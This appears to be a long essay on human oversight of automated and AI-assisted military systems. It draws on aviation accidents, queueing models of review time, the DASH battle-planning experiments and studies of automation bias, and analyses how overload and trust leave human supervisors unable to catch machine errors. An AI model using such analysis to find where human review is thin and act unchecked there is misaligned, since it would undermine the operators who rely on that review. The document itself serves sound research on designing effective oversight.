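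On Comair Flight 3272 in 1997, ice made the aircraft roll left, and the autopilot turned the control wheel right to resist. The autopilot gave no warning when the roll passed 25 degrees, the most it could command. It disconnected at 45 degrees, returning control to the pilots, and within two seconds the roll had reached 140 degrees. The pilots started correcting within a second, faster than drivers in almost any simulator study, but all 29 people aboard died. An earlier warning would have helped the pilots far more than quicker reactions.

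### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, software called MCAS kept taking authority back from the pilots. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. The captain brought the nose back up with a switch on his control column, but MCAS could push it down again five seconds after he released the switch. It did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

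On older 737s, a pilot could interrupt an automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser by pulling back on the column. Boeing disabled this for MCAS, which had to work while pilots were pulling back. The reliable way to stop MCAS was a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but Boeing's manuals for pilots didn't explain MCAS. The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, but they used the switches and landed safely.

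After the crash, Boeing directed pilots to those switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them in March 2019, but then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, and couldn't because the aircraft was flying too fast. Electric power to the stabiliser came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. An override that pilots know about can therefore still be unusable in the conditions that call for it.

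Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of fault within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and can't push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

### The Überlingen collision

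On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner was approaching a cargo aircraft at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, told the airliner to descend. Seven seconds later, the airliner's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and the matching system on the cargo aircraft issued one to descend. The controller couldn't see either instruction, and he repeated his own. The airliner's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft.

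The two crews in the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, would probably have avoided each other if both had followed the air traffic controller or both had followed the collision-avoidance system. German investigators found that the rules about which of the two to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even when a controller says the opposite.

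This case is difficult for the view that a human order should always win. The two systems had coordinated their instructions, and one crew undid the plan for both aircraft by following a human instead. Similarly, if two warships' computers have divided the incoming missiles between them, a captain who vetoes one shot may leave a missile that neither ship will engage. His veto should still work, but the other ship's crew need to know about it at once.

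### A system that takes control and gives it back

The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and returns control once the danger has passed. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the desert. The system pulled it out of the dive, and he recovered consciousness and flew on.

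The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already, and a pilot who is awake can override it. Treating a person's silence as permission is risky with most machines, but here silence is evidence that the pilot may be unconscious, in which case waiting for an answer would kill him.

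MCAS was also designed to correct a dangerous angle without the pilots' approval, but the F-16 system intervenes briefly and its pilots know about it. Its task is also much easier, because the ground doesn't move. The F-16 system would be a poor model for a weapon that fires whenever its operator fails to reply, because an operator may be silent for many reasons, including doubt about the target.

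### What a usable way back requires

A hold-fire button on the destroyer's gun would need to stay in force until a person released it, unlike the switch on the Lion Air captain's column. It would have to work the same way in every mode, so that a sailor needn't remember which one was active. The display should show what the gun is about to shoot at and why, early enough for even a slow crew in poor conditions to decide. If the radar first detects a missile at two miles, no button can give the crew that much time, so the captain has to change the gun's setting beforehand.

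Someone also has to decide what the machine does when no one presses anything. Stopping doesn't always make it harmless. A car that stops on a quiet street usually does no harm, but one that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and Comair's autopilot did great harm by disengaging. If the destroyer's gun stops firing, a friendly helicopter is safer but the ship is in more danger.

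The right fallback can also change during a mission. A supply robot that loses its link might reasonably stop and wait under trees, but not on the only bridge its brigade can use to retreat. If the commander hasn't specified where it may stop, a default meant to be cautious could block the retreat.

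## How fast people can review decisions

A hold-fire button is useful only if somebody can press it in time. Whether they can depends on how much time is left once they can see what the machine will do, and on how many other decisions they are handling. A commander can estimate both before delegating.

### Calculating the intervention window

Suppose a loitering munition will attack any enemy vehicle it finds unless its operator stops it. Its camera picks up a vehicle 40 seconds before impact, and the operator has only part of that time to decide whether to stop the attack.

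| Step | Seconds lost | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| The camera picks up the vehicle | – | 40 |
| The munition cannot break off in the last part of its dive | 5 | 35 |
| The software recognises the vehicle as a target | 2 | 33 |
| The picture travels to the operator | 1 | 32 |
| The screen displays an alert | 1 | 31 |
| The order to stop travels back | 1 | 30 |

The intervention window is therefore 30 seconds. In that time, the operator has to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide, and press the button. If these take 3, 10, 5 and 2 seconds, he needs 20 seconds and has 10 to spare. But if he spends the first 12 seconds looking at another screen, he presses the button two seconds too late.

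A faster radio link could add at most two seconds to this window. Making the munition circle once before it dives might add a minute, but the vehicle could drive away in that time.

### When decisions queue up

Suppose the operator supervises many munitions and is meant to review each target they select. If they select λ targets per minute and he can review at most μ per minute, then when λ exceeds μ, at least a fraction 1 − μ/λ of the targets go unreviewed. If they select 12 targets a minute and he can review three, at least 75% go unreviewed, however well he organises his work.

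It might seem that he can keep up as long as λ is below μ. But cases arrive irregularly, so several may come at once, and one difficult review delays every case behind it. The simplest model of a queue assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. The chance that waiting and review together take longer than t minutes is then:

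P(late) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

If reviews average 20 seconds, μ is 3 per minute, and for the 30-second window t is 0.5 minutes. When two cases arrive each minute, the operator is busy only two-thirds of the time, but the chance that a case misses the window is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. At one case a minute, the chance is about 37%.

This formula assumes that the operator works through every case in order, including those whose windows have already closed. If expired cases leave the queue at once, the operator spends no time on them, and the chance of a miss becomes (1 − ρ)p / (1 − ρp), where p is the chance given by the first formula and ρ is λ/μ.

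| Cases per minute | Share of time busy if he works through every case | Missed if expired cases stay | Missed if expired cases leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | Near 0% | 22% | 22% |
| 1 | 33% | 37% | 28% |
| 2 | 67% | 61% | 34% |
| 2.5 | 83% | 78% | 37% |

Clearing expired cases from the screen is therefore an easy improvement, though the munitions have already attacked by the time a case expires. The 22% of misses in the top row come entirely from reviews that take more than 30 seconds even without a queue. At two cases a minute, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut misses from 61% to about 27%, but no number of reviewers would bring them below 22%.

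The model assumes that every case has the same window and that the reviewer's attention is unbroken. Real attacks come in bursts, which lengthens the queue, but a reviewer who can pick out the doubtful cases first may do better than one who takes them in order. The exact percentages are less reliable than the general result that a reviewer with plenty of idle time can still be late for most cases.

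Software that helps the reviewer can also lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyse offices where an AI program drafts work and people check it. They use a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

Average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here, c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average, so it measures how uneven they are. In the example with two cases a minute, c is 1 and the average wait is 40 seconds. If every review took exactly 20 seconds, c would be 0 and the average wait would halve.

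Suppose AI summaries let the operator finish nine out of ten reviews in 10 seconds, but the tenth summary contains a confusing error and that review takes 100 seconds. The average review time falls from 20 seconds to 19, so a manager who measured only that would think the software had helped, even though the average wait rises from 40 seconds to about 50.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it is rational for reviewers to check less when drafts pile up. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so reviewers let more drafts through unexamined and spend less time on those they examine. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but it suggests that scrutiny may fall even when reviewers are not lazy and do not have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence.

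### How many robots one person can supervise

Robots don't all need attention at once, so one person can supervise several by moving between them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots one person can operate, which they call fan-out, is:

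Fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE = NT/IE + 1

A patrol robot that works alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help takes up a tenth of a person's time, so one person could run ten.

Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but usually makes it less useful. They also note that more autonomy may not help if the robot's instructions become much harder to write, and that a robot may appear to be doing well while it heads quickly into a dead end. This last problem is worse with weapons. A robot that efficiently attacks the wrong vehicles may never fall below its performance threshold, so by the formula it would need no attention. Fan-out estimates how many robots a person can keep working, but that person may be able to prevent serious mistakes in far fewer.

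The formula also assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time it spends waiting (WT), and call the time a person spends helping it interaction time (IT):

Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each patrol robot waits an average of 60 seconds for its 30 seconds of help, the estimate falls from ten robots to four. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

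To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The participants used one of four displays, ranging from a plain table to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. When the work was heavy, accounting for the waits reduced the number of drones one person was predicted to be able to supervise. The reduction ranged from 36% with the automatic system to 67% with the worst-affected display.

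Operators' failure to notice problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time when few plans had to change, and 72% when many did. People using a display that recommended schedule changes did particularly badly under heavy workloads, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. The percentages are rough because only three people used each display, but the experiment suggests that operators with spare time may not spend it on the machine that needs attention.

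Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. The operator in the queue example is below that level at two cases a minute, so a manager who checked only the operator's workload would probably find nothing wrong.

### AI planners and human staffs

Planning usually allows more time than firing does, but AI has sharply increased the number of plans that people might have to review. The US Air Force has measured this in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one part of a battle staff's work.

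The first DASH experiment, in spring 2025, focused on which actions were possible and permissible against a given object. Battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time with the software, which produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with people's. Since the unaided scenario always came first, practice may explain some of the improvement.

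In the second experiment, which involved matching weapons to targets, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, Major General Robert Claude told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Not all of the AI plans would have worked, and their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The official account, Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), says the software was about as accurate as people, and mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time.

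*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes a third test, in which people and tools had to produce fuller plans, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

| Experiment | People alone | With AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
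| DASH 1 | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster | On par |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | On par overall, but some AI plans unworkable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 52% of human options not viable, against 3% for the best tool |

The Air Force deliberately gave the human planners in DASH 3 unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and some were fairly junior, Colonel John Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced staff performs on familiar work. The comparison also favoured the best tool, because the company behind it had reformatted all the briefing data to suit its software. The tools' error rates are likely to be out of date, since developers built them quickly and with the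 AI of 2025. Generating these plans is also only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out.

The speed difference is too large for these caveats to explain, and it makes the reviewer the bottleneck. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need more than 33 hours to review them. Nobody needs 300 solutions to one problem, so the software could show only its best three for each. The officer could then review all 60 in 20 minutes, but would depend on the software's ranking, as the officer using the targeting aid depended on its labels.

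Subtle errors also take longer than 20 seconds to find. If a plan takes one minute to generate and five to check, the whole job takes six minutes instead of 19. That is still a large gain, about threefold, but making the software ten times faster would save less than another minute. The sevenfold gain in DASH 1 is more useful to a commander than the 400-fold difference in output in DASH 2, because DASH 1 measured people and software working together.

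In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for all three functions in a larger experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports one captain's impression that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task and completed five or six in that time with the software. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that Ohlund said the early trends were similar to those in DASH, but the analysis was still under way.

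### Formal and real authority

An officer who approves plans faster than he can read them still has the right to reject any of them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right to decide formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A superior who knows as much as her subordinate has both. If she knows much less, and their aims are reasonably close, she usually does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, which leaves her with formal authority but gives the subordinate real authority.

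In one model of authority, a superior learns enough to judge a proposal with probability E. If she takes on more subordinates, she has less attention for each, so E falls and real authority passes to them, even though the organisation chart stays the same. Replacing the subordinates with software that proposes hundreds of plans an hour would have the same effect much faster.

Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior is more likely to approve a proposal unchecked when the decision is urgent. Suppose a program proposes to an officer a plan for jamming an enemy radar. On average, its plans are 80% as effective as those she would choose if fully informed. Each second of checking gives her a 1 in 20 chance of finding the better plan, but nobody is jamming the radar while she checks.

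With each extra second of checking, she loses 0.8 of a second's full benefit and gains 1/20 × 0.2 of a second's full benefit for every second that remains. The loss and gain are equal when 80 seconds remain. So if friendly aircraft need jamming for the next five minutes, she should check for up to three minutes and 40 seconds, then approve the plan anyway. If they need it for only one minute, she should approve the plan immediately.

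That conclusion depends on an unchecked plan being better than no plan. This is a fair assumption for jamming a radar, but not for bombing a building that may be full of civilians, where an officer who hasn't had time to check should usually refuse. Her real authority therefore depends partly on whether she is in the loop or on it. In the loop, she can refuse every strike she can't check, though she may lose some genuine targets, whereas on the loop, strikes she is too busy to check go ahead unless she stops them.

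In the model, overload also has a benefit that doesn't apply to software. Subordinates put more effort into proposals when they expect the boss to be too busy to overrule them, so Aghion and Tirole find that the best organisations always overload their managers to some extent. A planning program searches just as carefully when an officer may reject its work, so a commander who overloads himself with machine proposals loses control without gaining any extra initiative.

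Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that if a machine finishes an action before a human can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. That claim seems too strong for cases like the destroyer's gun, where the captain has authorised the shots in advance. It is more accurate when the commander believed somebody would review the shots.

### Review against a faster enemy

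The main argument against human review is that an enemy may do without it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI can cut the time for observing and analysing to almost nothing, but a cycle that waits for a human decision still runs at human speed. If an enemy lets its machines decide, its cycle could be many times faster, and review meant as a safeguard would put the side using it at a disadvantage.

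The article's best evidence is from computer security. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. This time fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A defender has time to spend an hour reviewing a repair if attackers need a day, but that review leaves the network open to attack if they need only minutes.

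The article also poses a dilemma. A reviewer who repeats all the machine's work removes most of the benefit of using it, and one who doesn't adds little protection. But checking work is often much easier than producing it. For example, an officer who knows the weather can see that a plan uses the wrong sensor without planning the strike again. Such checks work best for errors that people know to look for, so they only partly resolve the dilemma.

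A better reply is that many decisions aren't urgent enough for the delay from review to matter. The article accepts that people should make most defence decisions, including those in planning, intelligence and logistics, and limits its argument to cases where speed determines the outcome. Suppose aircraft need an hour to reach a bridge. If a human staff takes 19 minutes to plan the attack, the total is 79 minutes. Software that plans it in one minute cuts the total to 61, and a five-minute review raises that to 66. If the officer reviews the plan after the aircraft take off and while they are still in flight, the review adds no delay.

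How much a review delay handicaps a side depends on the kind of decision. A bridge will still be there in an hour, but a mobile missile launcher may not be. Small delays can also accumulate when a headquarters makes hundreds of decisions a day, and a staff that is always five minutes late may keep planning for a situation that has already changed. Commanders can measure the handicap by timing the whole operation with and without the review. A side that used the 70%-valid tool from DASH 2 without checking would act sooner, but three in every ten recommendations it carried out would be bad.

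Oktenli agrees that slowing every machine to human speed would give the enemy an advantage. He would let machines take low-risk, reversible actions by themselves, such as collecting more sensor data. Before a high-stakes action, the machine would wait a limited time for approval and abort if none came. This would suit the loitering munition, which can look for another target later, but not a destroyer's gun defending against an incoming missile two miles away.

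A commander can also reduce the number of decisions that need review, for instance by limiting how often a machine may act. If the operator's munitions sent him one case every two minutes instead of four, and expired cases stayed in the queue, he would miss about 29% of them instead of 61%. Most of the remaining misses would come from reviews that take longer than 30 seconds, and only a longer window or a quicker way of checking could prevent these misses.

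## Experiments on people who supervise automation

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a mistake. Suppose the operator of the loitering munitions gets one case every ten minutes and has a minute to review each. If the software has been right for a month, he may glance at its next target for two seconds and let the attack go ahead. Psychologists have studied supervisors in this position for decades, mostly in simulated cockpits, power stations and air traffic control rooms.

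### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the operator's remaining work more difficult. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones they couldn't work out how to automate. The better the machine is, the less often those tasks come up, so operators have had little practice when they face the hardest moments.

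An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned by running the process by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

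Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manual plants, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency may have to act before understanding the situation.

Watching a machine that rarely fails is difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can monitor the machine, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. The machine may also mask a fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot on Comair Flight 3272 did when it turned the wheel against the roll.

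Bainbridge doubted that people could check the decisions of a computer installed because it handles more information, faster, than they can. In her view, a person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She called checking such decisions "an impossible task", which seems too strong. A captain can see that a gun is tracking the wrong ship without repeating the radar's calculations. Her description fits better when the display gives no sign of the mistake.

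### Losing track of the situation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument by having people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gave advice, until the program failed. They measured situation awareness, or how well people know what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Participants with more automation had less awareness and took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people passively took in an answer instead of working on the problem. People with more automation did not report a significantly lighter workload, so having less to do probably doesn't explain the loss of awareness.

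Supervisors may not notice that they have lost track of what the automation is doing. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond. They were slower to recognise hazards than people who were driving themselves. A captain who asks the crew whether they are following what the gun is doing may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

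Situation awareness is only a rough guide to how well people will perform. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association between awareness and performance.

### The lumberjack effect

If automation helps while it works but leaves people worse off when it fails, more automation should increase both the benefit and the harm. Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues had looked for the effect in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

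The systems in each experiment were ranked from least to most automated. A system ranked higher if it did more of the same function, or if it also took on a later one in the four-function model, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The ranking was compared with people's results using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if every increase in automation brings a higher score and −1 if every increase brings a lower one. Three systems make three pairs, so if the more automated system has the higher score in two pairs and the lower score in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

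| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people generally did better at routine work and worse after a breakdown. The reduction in workload fell just short of statistical significance. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large, so an aid that delays its user by one second after a breakdown and an aid that causes a crash could both score −1.

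The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared software for analysing information with software for choosing an action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if breakdowns are a serious concern. Their explanation is plausible, because a person who has to choose must look at the evidence first and is already partway to taking over. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a general rule.

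### Reactor crews and airline pilots

Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticize levels of automation, object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Ten of the 12 correlations from those four were zero, but a zero means only that the experiment found no significant difference, and small experiments often miss real differences. Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, one of the four, had three people per display, and another had six participants.

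A third study gives better support to the lumberjack effect. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 airline pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Some pilots had a display that showed where the ice was, some had one that gave commands for responding to it, and some had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots who used them did worse than pilots who had none, and the command display did more harm than the one that showed the ice's location. The meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns as failures, so this result did not contribute to its failure score.

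*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of how the degree of automation affects licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale reactor simulator. Eight crews worked through four scenarios, with software that took over more or less of their written procedures. In each scenario, a crew spent about half an hour testing the pressure-relief system, and one relief valve stuck open. Later, a fault elsewhere and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the plant use that system again, and the crew had to close a second valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant. More automation did not measurably worsen the crews' handling of the fault or change their workload, and their awareness scores rose.

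*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes three other reactor studies that also failed to support the theory. In one, software took the plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers flagged 17 moments when operators had probably lost track, but they concluded, after experts examined those moments, that the expected decline was absent. In another, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming responses to faults, although most participants were engineers working alone. In the third, researchers tried to rank six realistic scenarios by level of automation, but they could get almost any ranking depending on which technical measure they used, which is a problem for predicting performance from a level.

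Wickens and colleagues reply that the licensed-crew experiment was not a proper test, because the software guiding the crews never failed. A valve failed instead, and fault-management software might well help people handle that. The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, so an operator could score well without knowing whether a valve was open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased.

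In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stand by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios to increase statistical power and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They give the operators' complaints less weight, since people may simply dislike unfamiliar software.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a failure of automation. The automatic procedure stopped because the software couldn't continue until the stuck valve had closed. The automation had in effect stopped working, but it had not given the crew false information. A display that wrongly showed the valve as closed would have been much harder to deal with. An officer with a targeting aid faces the same two kinds of failure. If the video freezes, she knows to look elsewhere, but if the aid shows a label on the wrong truck with high confidence, she has no reason to. The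 reactor crews are reasonable evidence that automation need not dull trained people's response to a visible fault. The airline pilots are a better guide to how people respond to errors that look like normal output.

The two sides also disagree about whether results from students apply to professionals. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has addressed this with three large experiments on novices doing common control-room tasks, followed by a fourth on formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Comparing the two groups on the same tasks should be more informative than comparing experiments that also differ in other ways.

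### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a machine too little. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem the machine didn't flag, and errors of commission, when a person follows its bad advice. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) demonstrated both kinds of error in a simulated flying task. All participants could see instruments that were always correct, and some also had an automated aid that was usually correct. When the aid didn't flag an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without an aid. When it recommended something the instruments contradicted, users followed it about two-thirds of the time.

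*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Complacency and automation bias both affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Automation bias also affected teams, so adding a second officer may not help if both look at the same recommendation.

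Skipping checks can seem sensible even when no queue has built up. Suppose a program picks a wrong target once in 1,000 cases and a proper check takes 20 seconds. A supervisor who checks everything will spend about five and a half hours checking for each error he finds. If he also has a radio to answer and a map to update, those tasks will nearly always seem more useful. He may be right about that in each case and still let through a strike on a wrong target.

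An aid can also cause omissions by directing attention. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation failed once. One tool highlighted aircraft that were on course to conflict or nearly conflict, and left the person to separate them. Another resolved the conflicts itself, and some participants had both.

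| Tools provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Both | Resolving | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When only the resolving tool failed, reliable highlighting helped people notice the failure 23.6 seconds sooner. But when the highlighting failed, many people never looked at the aircraft it had left out. This failure was the hardest to notice, even though highlighting sounds like the more modest form of automation. That complicates the advice to automate analysis and leave the choice of action to people. An officer whose targeting aid highlights 20 vehicles out of 2,000 might likewise never look at a vehicle it wrongly left out.

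### Trusting AI to identify aircraft

People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI program. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them too trusting. However, the participants were members of the public identifying pictures in a survey, and no lives depended on their answers.

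*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants identify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, receive advice that is sometimes wrong, and then keep or change each answer. Comparing their first and final answers shows whether they trusted the AI too much, by changing a correct answer to match bad advice, or too little, by keeping a wrong answer despite good advice. A final score alone would not separate these two mistakes.

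How accurately an officer and an AI program identify aircraft together depends on how she settles their disagreements. Suppose the officer alone identifies 70% of aircraft correctly, the program identifies 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If there are only two possible answers, they will disagree on about 34 of every 100 aircraft. The program will be right about 27 of those, and the officer about seven. If she always accepts the program's answer, the pair will identify 90% of all the aircraft correctly. If she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, they will identify 80%, and if she could always tell who was right, they would identify 97%.

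The officer's review can therefore improve the results by up to seven percentage points, but only if she knows when to overrule the program. Overruling it more often to prove that she is exercising judgment would probably make the results worse. The gain may also be smaller in practice, because fog or a convincing decoy can fool the officer and the program at the same time.

### Approving and vetoing

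One way to keep supervisors involved is to make the machine wait for approval. Ruff and colleagues (2002) tested this in an experiment in which twelve people each supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The participants controlled the drones manually, approved each action the computer proposed, or let it act unless they objected. Half of them received advice from the computer that was correct only 95% of the time, and they were not told this.

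People performed clearly better with approval than with either manual control or the veto. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people with the 30-second veto also tended to perform worse, especially when plans changed often, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both experiments were small, but they suggest that the form of permission affects how people work as well as what happens if they say nothing. An approval request gives the supervisor a reason to look at every case, including those he might not think to check under a veto.

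The advantage may shrink as the number of requests grows. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run software, provide evidence from everyday use. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its agent Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

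Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In other words, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The extra interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they look, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. It is also unclear how many mistakes either group missed. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group of experienced users. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit later, so supervision habits that work for code could be disastrous with weapons.

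### Remedies that researchers have tried

Training seems to reduce complacency if it includes failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some trainees to rare errors by a program that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This fits fairly well with Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism, since people who practise with a machine that always works mostly learn to trust it. To maintain manual skills, Bainbridge suggested having operators run the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies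 rather than specific responses.

Explanations have mixed results. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found a benefit from showing operators what automation was doing when it controlled individual components, but not when it carried out whole procedures. Military planning tools are more like automation that carries out whole procedures, so a clear display of their reasoning may not be enough. An explanation can also be clear but wrong, and it takes time to read.

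A machine's stated confidence could help people decide which cases to check. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the low-confidence advice comes from a program described as still in testing and training. That is a general warning about the program, but an officer reviewing many targets also needs to know which answers are doubtful. If all of the program's errors have low confidence scores, checking the low-scoring cases will catch them. But if a decoy fools the program, the score may be high, and the officer will skip the case that most needs her attention.

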